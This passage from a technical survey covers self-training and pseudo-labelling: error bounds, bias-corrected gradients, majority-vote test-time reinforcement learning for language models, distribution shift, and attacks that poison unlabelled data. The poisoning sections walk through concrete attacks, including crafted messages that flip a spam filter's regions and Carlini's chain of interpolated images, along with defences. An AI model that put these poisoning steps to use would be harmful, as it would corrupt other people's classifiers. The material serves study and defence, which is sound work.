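If 10% of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, c = 9 and the classes don't overlap, the bound is 2.5%, a quarter of the original error. An overlap of μ = 0.5% raises it to about 3.6%. At c = 3 the first term equals the original error, a, so the theorem guarantees no improvement.

As in weak-to-strong generalization, a consistent student can copy a group of mistakes only by also mislabelling neighbours that have correct pseudo-labels.

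This bound applies to the student with the lowest possible loss over the whole distribution. For a real network trained on a finite sample, Wei and colleagues show that the number of unlabelled examples needed is polynomial in quantities that describe how sharply the network's output can change and how far the examples are from its decision boundary. The theorem explains why methods like FixMatch can work, but it does not guarantee a particular trained model's accuracy, because c and μ are hard to measure without labels.

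A spammer can break both assumptions. If a campaign's false invoices resemble only each other, they have no neighbours outside the campaign, so the student can copy the wrong label for all of them without penalty. Invoices that closely imitate real ones make the two classes neighbours, which increases μ.

### Measuring the teacher's bias and subtracting it

Another approach drops the assumptions about neighbours and uses the labelled examples to measure how wrong the pseudo-labels are. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) builds on a statistical method for estimating a single quantity.

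Suppose a fixed teacher flags 45% of 10,000 unlabelled messages as spam. It flags 43% of 200 labelled messages, but the user marked 50% of the 200 as spam. The teacher's rate there is seven percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for the whole mailbox is 45% + 7% = 52%.

Shoham and colleagues apply the same correction to every training step. A step follows the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters. Let g_true be the average gradient on n labelled examples with their true labels, g_teacher the average on the same examples with the teacher's labels, and G_teacher the average on N unlabelled examples with the teacher's labels. The estimate is

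g = g_true + λ(G_teacher − g_teacher),

with λ between 0 and 1. The labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, so G_teacher and g_teacher are equal on average, and the term in brackets averages to zero however bad the teacher is. The estimate is therefore unbiased for every λ. A good teacher reduces its variance, because g_true and g_teacher then fluctuate together and much of the fluctuation cancels.

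The best λ depends on two variances. Let σ² be the variance of the gradient from one example with its true label, σ_e² the variance of the difference that the teacher's label makes to that gradient, and r = n/N. Shoham and colleagues minimise a bound on the variance of g and get

λ = (1/(1 + r)) · σ²/(σ² + σ_e²).

If there are 100 unlabelled examples for each labelled one and σ_e² is a tenth of σ², λ is about 0.9 and their bound on the variance is about 0.4σ²/n. Labelled examples alone give σ²/n, so the correction reduces variance at least as much as having 2.5 times as many labels. With an equally noisy teacher (σ_e² = σ²), the bound is about 2σ²/n, which guarantees no gain. The proof loosens the bound by a factor of four, so it guarantees an improvement over labelled-only training only when σ_e² is below roughly a third of σ².

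Nobody knows these variances in advance, so the algorithm adjusts λ after each step to reduce the squared length of g. The average of g doesn't depend on λ, so a smaller average squared length means a smaller variance. Shoham and colleagues prove that learning λ this way adds only lower-order terms to the training time.

The correction matters most when the teacher fails on one group of examples. Suppose 10% of mail consists of false invoices, and the teacher calls all of them legitimate. With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled messages, about 10 false invoices have the right label and 1,000 have the wrong one. A model that weights every label equally learns that a false invoice has a 1% chance of being spam. Many methods average the two sets separately and add the averages, which gives the 10 right labels as much total weight as the 1,000 wrong ones and raises the learned chance to 50%.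 With the full correction, λ = 1, the teacher's mistakes on the 10 labelled invoices are subtracted and cancel its mistakes on the 1,000, so on average only the right labels remain.

Shoham and colleagues tested their method on regression and classification tasks, using synthetic and real data. They report that it outperformed ordinary pseudo-labelling when the teacher did poorly on a subgroup. It also outperformed earlier versions of the correction that set λ in advance.

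The method needs labelled examples from the group in question. If false invoices make up 1% of mail, there is a 37% chance that 100 labelled messages include none. The method also needs a teacher that was not trained on the same labelled examples, because a teacher that has memorised them seems to make no mistakes. If a spammer adds messages only to the unlabelled set, the term in brackets no longer averages to zero.

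### Language models that learn from their own majority

In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning, a form of self-training for language models that uses questions without known answers. For each question, the model generates many responses. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, responses that give this answer receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. The model is then trained to make rewarded responses more likely. It usually trains on the same questions it is tested on, without seeing the correct answers.

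The gains can be large. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model trained for mathematics, whose accuracy rose from 32.7% to 73.0% on the benchmark MATH-500 and from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024, a much harder set of 30 competition problems.

Training on the majority answer makes a model more consistent, which improves accuracy wherever the right answer was already the most common one. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) explains why the training can also help when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose 20 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer, 12 give the right one, and 32 give various other wrong answers. The 20 are wrongly rewarded and the 12 wrongly receive nothing, but the other 32 correctly receive nothing. The training is dangerous when most responses make the same mistake, because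 most of the rewards are then wrong.

### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can pick the wrong answer. The first, which they call population-majority bias, is that the answer the model would give most often over unlimited responses is wrong. The second is that this answer is right, but a different one wins by chance in the sample.

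Their analysis assumes a question with two possible answers and an odd number m of independent responses, each correct with probability ρ. Let B be 1 if ρ is below one half, so that the population majority is wrong, and 0 if ρ is above it. Let V be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the population majority. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

B + (1 − 2B)V, with V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²).

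This equals V when B = 0 and 1 − V when B = 1, because in the second case the vote is right only when the sample is unrepresentative.

With 65 responses and ρ = 0.7, the exponent is −2 × 65 × 0.04 = −5.2, so the vote errs with probability at most about 0.006. If ρ = 0.3, the exponent is the same, but the vote errs with probability at least 0.994. Adding responses therefore helps when ρ = 0.7 and makes the vote slightly worse when ρ = 0.3. The number of responses matters most when ρ is near one half. At ρ = 0.55, the error bound for 65 responses is 0.72, which is too weak to be useful, and lowering it to 0.006 takes about 1,040 responses.

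Average accuracy can rise even as accuracy falls on the questions where the majority answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on each of 80 questions and 30% of the time on each of 20 others, for an average accuracy of 62%. The majority vote picks the right answer to nearly all of the 80 and the wrong answer to nearly all of the 20. If training makes the model always give the winning answer, its average accuracy rises to about 80%, but its accuracy on the 20 questions falls from 30% to almost zero.

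Wang and colleagues' bound on the trained model's error includes the share of questions with a wrong population majority, here 20%, no matter how many questions and responses the model trains on. These questions can't be identified from the votes, because 45 votes out of 65 look the same for a wrong answer as for a right one. The two-answer assumption is a simplification, since the right answer to a problem with many possible answers can win with 30% of the votes if the wrong ones are scattered. The distinction between a wrong majority and an unlucky sample still holds in that case.

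### Agreement without accuracy

Wang and colleagues recorded a model learning its own mistakes when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME25, on which it initially scored 0.8%. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels stayed close to zero throughout. The share of responses that gave the most common answer rose steadily towards one, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. Anyone without the answer key would have seen only the growing agreement, which looks like progress.

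This run shows the mechanism well, but the model had almost no accuracy to lose. The full set of 30 combinations of five models and six benchmarks gives a better idea of the risk. Plain majority-vote training raised accuracy in 23, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. The worst measured loss was on MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, where the same small model fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. Wrong majorities at the start probably don't explain all of that loss, because another method that also learned from the model's own answers raised the score to 45.3%.

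That other method, Wang and colleagues' own, makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. It also stores responses to questions on which the model has become unanimous, so that later training doesn't overwrite them. It raised accuracy in 27 of the 30 combinations. It still collapsed on AIME25 with the model described above, as expected, because it deals with unlucky samples and not with wrong majorities.

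### What each remedy adds

Several other remedies appeared in 2026. They differ most in how much information they bring in from outside the model.

Mehrish and Vascon bring in none. They link responses that give the same answer, strengthen the links between responses with similar reasoning and high confidence, and then look for the group with the strongest mutual support. A correct minority can win this way, but it needs stronger links. To beat a group of 24 wrong responses, a group of 8 correct ones needs links about 3.3 times as strong. Higher confidence in the correct responses can make up this difference, though the difference grows if confidence is higher in the wrong ones. Without either the confidence or the similarity, the method did about as well as a plain vote.

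Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, also add no information, but their method can abstain. They found that the usual training algorithm magnifies weak majorities. It rescales the rewards for each question, so if a share f of the responses matches the vote, each matching response gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f). The weight is 3 when 10% match and 1/3 when 90% do, so the least reliable labels give each matching response the most weight. Their method accepts a label only if the top answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the second by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises answers that are both rare and generated with above-average uncertainty, because recognising a bad answer is easier than identifying the right one. Abstaining can stop a weak wrong majority from growing into a strong one, but a wrong answer with 90% of the votes passes both thresholds.

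In *TIMBRE*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask the same question in several ways. For questions about images, they pair the original or an altered image with the original or reworded text, which gives four versions. They score each answer by a weighted harmonic mean of its vote shares, which is low if the answer's share is low on any version. Suppose there are just two versions, and a wrong answer gets 60% of the votes on one and 15% on the other, while the right answer gets 35% on both. The ordinary average is higher for the wrong answer (37.5% to 35%), but the harmonic mean is higher for the right one (35% to 24%).

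As in FixMatch, the outside information is the designer's knowledge of which changes leave the answer the same. It exposes mistakes that depend on how the question is presented. A mistake the model makes in all four versions goes undetected, and because one model answers them all, the versions are far from independent views. The changes can also do damage, for example by obscuring a detail in a diagram. The method gives less weight to altered versions that shift the votes a lot, but Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that such a shift may be a useful correction.

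Only Liao and colleagues add evidence about whether an answer is correct. A second language model turns the calculations in each response into a short program, and a computer runs it. If the result matches the response's answer, that response counts as several votes, five in their best setting. Suppose 44 responses give a wrong answer and 20 give the right one. If 10 of the 20 pass the check and none of the 44 do, the right answer wins by 60 votes to 44. But if 5 of the wrong responses also pass, the wrong answer wins by 64 to 60. Such errors are realistic because the checks were right only 73 to 75% of the time. Counting only the verified responses therefore worked less well than giving them extra votes.

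The main results, each against training on a plain vote unless noted, are as follows.

| Remedy | Information from outside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mehrish and Vascon: similarity and confidence | None | Average gain of 21.7 points over the untrained model, against 20.4 for the plain vote |
| Yan and colleagues: selective labels | None | 8.4% against 2.6% on AIME25 (Qwen2.5-3B) |
| Lyu and colleagues: several versions of a question | Which changes preserve the answer | Better than rewards based on answer frequency in 16 of 18 settings |
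| Liao and colleagues: tool checks | The output of a program | 20.8% against 15.8% on AIME 2024 (Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B) |

We can't use these figures to rank the remedies, because the models, benchmarks and baselines differ. The two AIME results are based on 30 problems each, so a gain of five percentage points is one and a half problems. Yan and colleagues' method did worse than the plain vote on another benchmark, Minerva, with the same 3-billion-parameter model.

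Liao and colleagues' further experiments help show how much outside evidence matters. On AIME 2024, a second model that judged responses without running any code raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3%, and running the code raised it to 20.8%, so about half of the gain came from the tool. The clearest case is a set of logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie, because a solver can check a proposed solution exactly. Training on the plain vote lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the solver's checks raised it to 78.5%.

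Most questions have no such solver, so the obvious source of outside information is a small set of questions with known answers. If the majority vote is wrong on 20 out of 100 of these, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a standard error of four percentage points. A user would learn that the votes are unreliable, but not which of the other questions have wrong majorities. The estimate also assumes that all the questions come from the same source, and someone who can submit questions can violate that assumption by choosing ones on which the model's majority is wrong.

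## Unlabelled data from a different distribution

Labelled and unlabelled mail can differ even when nobody is trying to fool the filter. The labelled mail may date from January and the unlabelled mail from June, or the labelled mail may come from one office and the unlabelled mail from the whole company. These differences aren't chosen to exploit the filter's weak points, so the damage they do is a baseline for judging deliberate attacks.

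Unlabelled data from a different distribution can make pseudo-labels less reliable in three ways. The unlabelled set may contain examples that belong to none of the known classes, or it may contain the known classes in different proportions from the labelled set. The inputs may also differ so much that the classifier's confidence no longer reflects its accuracy.

### Examples of unknown classes

A classifier with ten classes has to divide its probability among those ten, even when the image belongs to none of them. If it gives a photo of a lamp a 97% probability of being a frog, FixMatch trains on the label "frog" as it would on any other label.

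Chen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with 40 labelled images. They kept 50,000 unlabelled images of the ten classes and added enough foreign images to make up 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of the pool. Some foreign images resembled those in CIFAR-10, such as photos from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. Others were house numbers, handwritten digits, textures or random noise. They ran FixMatch and three related methods, including FlexMatch, which adapts its threshold to each class. These are some of the results for the pool that was half foreign, averaged over five runs.

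| Foreign images | FixMatch accuracy | FlexMatch accuracy | Class concentration (FixMatch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 79.2% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 64.3% | 0.23 |
| House numbers | 70.5% | 69.4% | 0.55 |
| Handwritten digits | 67.8% | 70.5% | 0.50 |
| Random noise | 69.0% | 71.0% | 0.48 |

Accuracy typically varied by two to six points between runs, so the small differences mean little. With 10% foreign images, no source lowered FixMatch's average by even half a point.

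The unlabelled images most like the task's own did the most harm. CIFAR-100 images lowered FixMatch's accuracy by nine points, while house numbers lowered it by less than one. Probably little of the CIFAR-100 loss came from having fewer genuine images to train on. Each training step uses a fixed number of unlabelled images, so filling half the pool from either dataset halves the number of genuine ones.

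The last column is an index of how unevenly the model spreads its predictions. If p_c is the average probability of class c over the unlabelled images and K is the number of classes, the index is the sum over all classes of

p_c · ln(K · p_c).

The index is 0 when all classes are equally common and about 2.3 when everything falls into just one of ten classes. With house numbers, it nearly quadrupled while FixMatch's accuracy barely changed. Chen and colleagues call this accuracy masking, and conclude that accuracy alone can hide a deterioration in training. Their test set contains only genuine images, so accuracy on it doesn't measure what the model does with foreign ones. The accuracy figure is also the best reached at any point in training, while the index is an average over the last ten epochs. A user without a labelled test set could not identify that best point.

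However, the index probably overstates the hidden damage, because it includes the foreign images. If a model classified every genuine image correctly, with equal numbers in each class, but put every house number into one class, the index would be 0.63, higher than the measured 0.55. The index is therefore better evidence of contamination than of harm. Accuracy can also reveal the damage, since house numbers lowered FlexMatch's accuracy by almost ten points.

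The index is a practical warning sign because it needs no labels, but its baseline is classes of equal size. For example, a perfect filter would score 0.37 on a mailbox with 10% spam.

### Unknown class proportions

Many training methods are also designed for classes of equal size, and push their pseudo-labels towards equal shares. If only 100 of 1,000 unlabelled messages are spam and the method labels 500 as spam, at least 400 of those labels are wrong. Other methods estimate the class proportions during training, but the estimate depends on the model's own predictions, which are unreliable when the model has only a few labels per class.

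*Beyond Distribution Estimation* (Hou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE, a method that doesn't use the proportions. SAGE links images with similar internal representations, follows these links for five steps, and trains the network to give similar representations to the images they connect. It also gives less weight to a pseudo-label if the model's confidence, or the lead of the top class over the second, is below its running average. The final classification layer learns only from true labels. A second classification layer learns from both true labels and pseudo-labels, and SAGE discards it after training.

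Hou and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40 labelled and 11,650 unlabelled images. In the case with unequal class sizes, the largest unlabelled class was 150 times the size of the smallest, and the method had no information about which classes were large.

| Method | Equal classes | Unequal classes |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 58.8% | 48.4% |
| CGMatch (designed for equal classes) | 70.4% | 49.9% |
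| CPG (estimates the proportions) | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| SAGE | 77.0% | 61.2% |
| Ordinary training with all true labels | 90.5% | 76.0% |

SAGE was the most accurate of the semi-supervised methods in both cases, but its accuracy fell by about 16 points when the classes were unequal, more than that of FixMatch or CPG. Its advantage seems to come from learning better from few labels in general. Part of the loss is unavoidable, since even the model with all true labels lost more than 14 points, presumably because the rare classes had so few images.

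SAGE led by an average of 8.5 points across five datasets. The lead was over 24 points on house numbers with unequal classes, but less than two on CIFAR-100 with the most unequal classes tested. When Hou and colleagues added the components one at a time, the separate layer contributed 4.0 points, the weights 5.4 and the links between images 2.9. The method still assumes that the labelled and unlabelled data contain the same classes.

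### Two clusters that change places

When the inputs change, a classifier can misclassify all of them with high confidence. Suppose each message is a point in the plane. Spam forms a round cluster of radius 0.2 centred at (1, 0), and legitimate mail forms a similar one at (−1, 0). The filter learns a vertical boundary halfway between them. Both clusters then rotate around the origin by 30 degrees a month, and after six months they have swapped places.

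The January filter now gets every message wrong, with the same confidence it had when it got every message right. If it labels the July mail and retrains on those labels, it learns the same boundary again. No other method that uses only the January labels and the July messages can do better, because the unlabelled July mail looks exactly like the January mail.

The filter can adapt if it also uses the unlabelled messages from the months in between. In February, the spam cluster is centred 0.87 to the right of the old boundary, so all its points are still on the correct side by at least 0.67, and every pseudo-label is right. The filter then retrains and places its boundary as far as possible from both clusters, which turns the boundary by 30 degrees. The same procedure works in March and in each later month, so the filter still classifies every message correctly in July.

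The steps can be as large as about 78 degrees, because a step of θ degrees works as long as cos θ is greater than 0.2. Three steps of 60 degrees would work, but two steps of 90 degrees would not, because the old boundary would cut each cluster in half and half the pseudo-labels would be wrong. A filter that adapts to ordinary drift in this way will also adapt to drift that an attacker arranges.

### Gradual self-training on real images

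Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, named this procedure gradual self-training. They tested it on classifying gender in portraits of American high school seniors. A model trained on photos from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other photos from those years, but only about 75% on photos from 1969 to 1973. They also trained a model on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees.

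| Use of unlabelled images | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final images only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all images pooled together | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training, in order | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The pooled model had access to the same intermediate images, so most of the gain on the digits comes from using them in order.

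The model also needs regularization, which limits its complexity, to make its boundary move as the data changes. In the two-cluster example, the January boundary still fits all of February's pseudo-labels, so training a filter only to fit them can leave the boundary where it is until it is too late to correct it. Regularization favours a boundary far from both clusters. Without it, accuracy in a separate experiment fell from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits and from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits.

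For gradual self-training to work, individual examples have to change gradually, not just the overall mix. Kumar and colleagues replaced the intermediate digits with mixtures of nearly upright and strongly rotated ones, increasing the rotated share by a twentieth at each step. Gradual self-training then reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as adapting in a single jump. If a new kind of spam grows slowly from 1% to 50% of the mail, each message is still as unfamiliar as it would be after a sudden switch.

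### How error grows with the number of steps

Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers linear classifiers. It uses a loss between 0 and 1 that is never below the error rate. Let m be the margin the classifier tries to keep between its boundary and the examples, and ρ the farthest any example moves within its class in one step. If ρ is less than m, the loss after T steps is at most

β^(T+1) · (α + sampling error), with β = 2/(1 − ρ/m),

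where α is the loss at the start, and the sampling error shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples per step grows. The theorem assumes that some linear classifier has a loss of at most α at every step, and that the proportions of the classes stay constant.

If examples move by half the margin at each step, β is 4. With unlimited data and an initial loss of 0.1%, the bound is about 26% after three steps and useless after four. Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the loss itself grows exponentially, doubling every two steps until it reaches 50%. But when α is zero and data are unlimited, as with the two clusters, the loss stays at zero.

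Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that adds errors instead of multiplying them. With n unlabelled examples per step and an average distance Δ between successive distributions, it is

α + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)),

where O and Õ hide constants and, in the second case, logarithms. It also covers many more kinds of classifier and loss. The improvement relies on a lemma that a sufficiently smooth classifier's loss can't differ between two distributions by more than a constant times the distance between them.

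That lemma also applies if the original classifier is left unchanged. The distance from the first distribution to the last is at most TΔ, so the unchanged classifier's final loss is at most α plus a constant times TΔ. The newer bound therefore limits the harm that gradual self-training can do, but doesn't show that it beats leaving the classifier unchanged. For the two clusters, the newer bound is too large to be informative, and the earlier theorem explains the success.

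In experiments on four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that error fell and then rose as the number of steps increased. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that, with another method, accuracy rose with more intermediate distributions and then levelled off.

If the designer can construct the intermediate data, Wang and colleagues recommend staying close to the shortest path between the two distributions, as does *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023). But their distance takes labels into account, and the final labels are unknown. A path based only on the unlabelled messages would fail for the two clusters, because the January and July messages look the same, so the shortest path between them has length zero.

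### Importance weighting and overlap

Importance weighting, which gives more weight to training examples typical of the new data, needs no intermediate steps. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, start from the standard identity

average loss on new data = average of w(x, y) · loss on training data,

where w(x, y) is the probability of the example in the new distribution divided by its probability in the training distribution.

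Suppose newsletters make up 80% of the labelled mail and invoices 20%, and these shares are reversed in the new mail. Each newsletter then gets a weight of 0.25 and each invoice a weight of 4. A filter that misclassifies 1% of newsletters and 10% of invoices has an error rate of 2.8% on the labelled mail. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1% + 0.2 × 4 × 10% = 8.2%, which is the filter's error rate on the new mail.

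This requires overlap: everything in the new distribution must also be possible in the training distribution. If 5% of new messages are of a kind that never occurred before, reweighting the old ones cannot show how the filter handles them. Kinds that were rare in training are almost as difficult. If a kind of message rises from 0.1% of mail to 10%, its weight is 100, and in a training set of 1,000 a single message may determine a tenth of the estimate. Kumar and colleagues note that even with overlap, the weights often grow exponentially with the number of features. For example, if each of 20 independent features of a message has become twice as likely, its weight is over a million.

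Importance weighting fails on the two clusters after only one month, because each has moved by 0.52 and no longer overlaps its old position. It also fails in July, even though the messages then overlap perfectly with January's. The usual way to estimate the weights without new labels is to assume covariate shift and compare only the messages, which gives every message a weight of 1.

Kumagai and colleagues point out that unlabelled data generally can't show which type of shift has occurred. Their own method works for any type, but it needs two small unlabelled sets from the new distribution with different class proportions, and someone has to supply those proportions. If one folder of email is 90% spam and another 10%, the differences between them show how spam and legitimate email now look.

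### Promises to do no worse

Some methods aim to guarantee that adding unlabelled data won't make a classifier worse than one trained on labelled data alone. The method in *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori, 2026) does this without assuming that classes form clusters. It uses the unlabelled data only to improve the estimate of the classifier's risk.

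Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a filter catches 90% of the labelled spam. It therefore catches spam amounting to 45% of all mail and misses spam amounting to 5%. If it flags 46% of the unlabelled mail, the extra 1% must be legitimate messages flagged by mistake. The error rate is 5% + 1% = 6%, calculated without any labelled legitimate mail.

The usual estimate from both kinds of labelled mail is also correct on average, and so is any weighted combination of the two estimates. Hirose and colleagues choose the combination with the lowest variance. Its variance can't be higher than the usual estimate's, because they could give the other estimate no weight.

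The gain depends on how the labels are divided between the classes. If the filter errs equally often on both kinds of mail and the user has marked 10 spam and 90 legitimate messages, the best combination cuts the variance by 64%, making the estimate as precise as one from 50 labels of each kind. If the user already has 50 of each, there is no gain.

The calculation behind this promise assumes unlimited unlabelled data and a fixed classifier, and the user has to estimate the variances needed to find the best combination. The promise concerns the variance of the risk estimate, so it doesn't ensure that every trained classifier will be better. However, Hirose and colleagues also prove a bound that links lower variance to better learning.

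The user must also know the class proportions, and the unlabelled data must come from the same distribution as the labelled data. Suppose spam rises to 60% of the unlabelled mail, while the filter's error rates on spam and on legitimate mail stay the same. The filter now flags 54.8% of the unlabelled mail. With the old proportions, the formula gives false alarms as 9.8% of that mail and an overall error rate of 14.8%. The true error rate is 6% on the old mix and 6.8% on the new one. To correct the estimate, the user needs to know the new share of spam.

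## Poisoned unlabelled data

The differences between labelled and unlabelled data described so far arise without malice. Suppose instead that an attacker poisons a fixed pool of unlabelled mail by adding messages before training, but can't alter the few messages the user has marked. The attacker doesn't need to forge labels, because the learner will label the added messages itself.

### One message that joins two classes

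Redundancy implies that all messages in a connected component of the graph of texts and servers share a label. A spammer can violate this by sending the text of a genuine newsletter from a spam server. This message is an edge between a legitimate text and a spam server, so it joins a legitimate component to a spam one.

In the earlier graph of 1,000 texts and 1,000 servers, half of each spam, about 7,000 messages are enough to join each class into one component. A single copied newsletter then connects the two classes. If the user has marked only spam, the rote learner labels all mail as spam. If the user has marked messages of both kinds, no pair of rules fits both the labels and the links, so the unlabelled data eliminate every candidate rule instead of narrowing the choice.

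A more careful learner could discard the fewest messages needed to separate the marked spam from the marked legitimate mail. This easily removes one false link. But each text and each server occurs in about seven messages, so only about 12 other messages connect a marked message to the rest of the graph. Suppose the user has marked one message of each kind. Once the spammer has sent more than about 12 copies, using different newsletters and servers, the learner discards fewer messages by cutting off one of the marked messages and giving everything else the opposite label. Extra labels make the attack harder, since with ten marked messages of each kind the spammer needs about 120 copies.

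### Eight messages against a small shop

A spammer controls both views of a message, so conditional independence is as easy to break as redundancy.

In the mailbox example, again with invented numbers, the suspicious phrase flags 32% of spam and 8% of legitimate mail (noise rates of 0.68 and 0.08), and the flags serve as noisy labels for the other view. Suppose the filter divides that view into regions, such as all messages that link to a particular site, and labels a region as spam if more than 20% of its messages are flagged. This threshold is halfway between 8% and 32%. It is also the flag rate above which most of a region's labels are spam once the filter has added noise to equalise the two error rates.

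One region contains 50 legitimate messages that link to a small shop, and the phrase occurs in 4 of them. An attacker sends k messages that contain both the phrase and a link to the shop, so the flagged share becomes

(4 + k)/(50 + k).

Seven messages raise it to 19.3%, and eight raise it to 20.7%, at which point the filter labels all 50 legitimate messages as spam. By adding less than 1% to the mailbox, the attacker has made the filter misclassify a tenth of the legitimate mail.

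Random noise rarely pushes the flagged share above 20%. If each of the 50 messages has an independent 8% chance of being flagged, this happens about once in 600 cases, and with 500 messages it would practically never happen. An attacker, however, only needs to add messages in proportion to the size of the region, a little over 15% of the number of genuine messages, or 76 for a region of 500. Collecting more mail therefore doesn't help if the attacker's share of it stays the same.

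The attack also works in reverse. If a spammer's server has sent 50 spam messages and the filter has flagged 16 of them, sending 30 harmless messages from the same server lowers the flagged share to 20%, and the filter then accepts all of the server's mail.

The filter could count each sender only once per region, so the attacker would need eight senders instead of one. A marked message from the shop would also expose the mistake, but if the user has marked 12 random messages out of 1,000, there is only a 46% chance that at least one of them is from this region.

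### The limit for malicious noise

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit that applies to every learning algorithm when an adversary controls a share η of the labelled examples and may choose both their descriptions and their labels. Suppose one kind of message makes up a share ε of genuine mail, and the learner doesn't yet know whether it is spam. The adversary makes all its examples of this kind and gives them the wrong label. In the training set, the share of correctly labelled messages of this kind is then (1 − η)ε, and the share of wrongly labelled ones is η. These are equal when

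η = ε/(1 + ε).

An adversary who controls enough of the examples can make the training data look the same whether a certain kind of message is spam or legitimate. The learner can then only guess, however much data it has, and a wrong guess gives an error of ε. For example, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 5% if the adversary controls 4.8% of the examples. Random noise is far less harmful, since many kinds of rule can be learned to any desired accuracy even when 40% of labels are wrong at random.

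In co-training, the flag on a message's text serves as the label for its other view, so an attacker who writes the text in effect chooses the label. Genuine flags are also noisy, which makes them easier to outweigh. If the attacker adds 12 flagged messages to the shop's region, the region then contains 16 flagged and 46 unflagged messages. A region of 50 spam messages, 16 of them flagged, has the same counts after a spammer adds 12 unflagged ones. No rule that relies on the flags can distinguish these regions, whatever its threshold. With accurate labels, the same attack would take 50 added messages. The noise multiplies the number of messages the attacker needs by 1 − α − β, here 0.24. The same quantity determines how much mail an honest learner needs.

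### A chain of examples

Self-training methods such as FixMatch pass labels between similar examples instead of between views. Carlini's *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* exploits this in the first attack on modern methods that poisons only the unlabelled data. The attacker wants the model to give one target image a chosen wrong label. Adding a single image near the boundary between the classes tends to fail because the model gives it the correct pseudo-label, so the attacker adds a chain of images that changes in small steps from a labelled image of the desired class into the target.

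The model first learns the labelled image. It then becomes confident that the next image in the chain, which is almost identical, has the same label. Training on that prediction makes it confident about the image after that. In one run that Carlini recorded, the model had begun to learn the start of the chain after ten passes through the data, and the label reached the target after 80. Gradual self-training works by the same process when real data drift in small steps.

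The chain barely affects guarantees about average error. In Wei and colleagues' theorem, the chain raises μ, the probability that an example has a neighbour from another class. If μ rises by 0.1 percentage points and c = 9, the bound on the student's error rises by only about 0.2 points. The bound can hold while the attack succeeds, because the attacker targets a single image. In the experiments, the poisoned models also kept their normal test accuracy.

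Carlini tested the attack on FixMatch and two related methods, MixMatch and UDA, using three image datasets. The attack succeeded in 67% of attempts when the chain made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and in 91% when it made up 0.5%. Each combination of settings had only eight attempts, so a result of seven out of eight is compatible with a true success rate from about 47% to nearly 100%. In a larger test on FixMatch, with shortened training and 1,600 pairs of starting and target images, the attack succeeded 51% of the time.

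The attacker in these tests knew at least one labelled image. Without that knowledge, only about half of the attacks produced the desired label even when they poisoned 1% of the data, although all of them made the model misclassify the target.

More accurate methods were more vulnerable. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time against the three recent methods, but rarely against four older ones that were only about 60% accurate. Carlini suggests that the better methods learn more from the unlabelled data, including the attacker's part. When he lowered the recent methods' accuracy by training them less thoroughly, they became harder to poison. He concedes that he may have unintentionally designed the attack to suit recent methods, though he thinks its simplicity makes this unlikely.

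Accuracy gained from more labels is different. These are the successes in eight attempts on CIFAR-10, with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned.

| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| UDA | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 7 |

More labels protected MixMatch and UDA but did not help FixMatch. They would also protect the learner that cuts links in the graph. Each cell covers eight attempts, so only the larger differences are worth interpreting.

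### Two ways to find the chain

Checking every unlabelled image by hand would remove the reason for using unlabelled data, so Carlini looked for automatic ways to find suspicious ones. One defence groups images by similarity and removes the largest group, since the poisoned images in a chain closely resemble each other. It found the poisoned images in his attacks, but it depends on how similarity is measured. If the measure only compares pixels, an attacker could avoid detection by slightly shifting or recolouring the images.

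His other defence tracks how the model's predictions change during training. If the prediction for one image changes, and the prediction for another changes in the same way one pass later, the first image has probably influenced the second. Many images influence an ordinary image, while the poisoned images in a chain mostly influence one another. When the attack had succeeded, the defence separated the poisoned images from the clean ones perfectly. When the attack had failed, it still found every poisoned image but also removed 0.1% of the clean ones. The user has to train twice, once to find the poisoned images and once without them.

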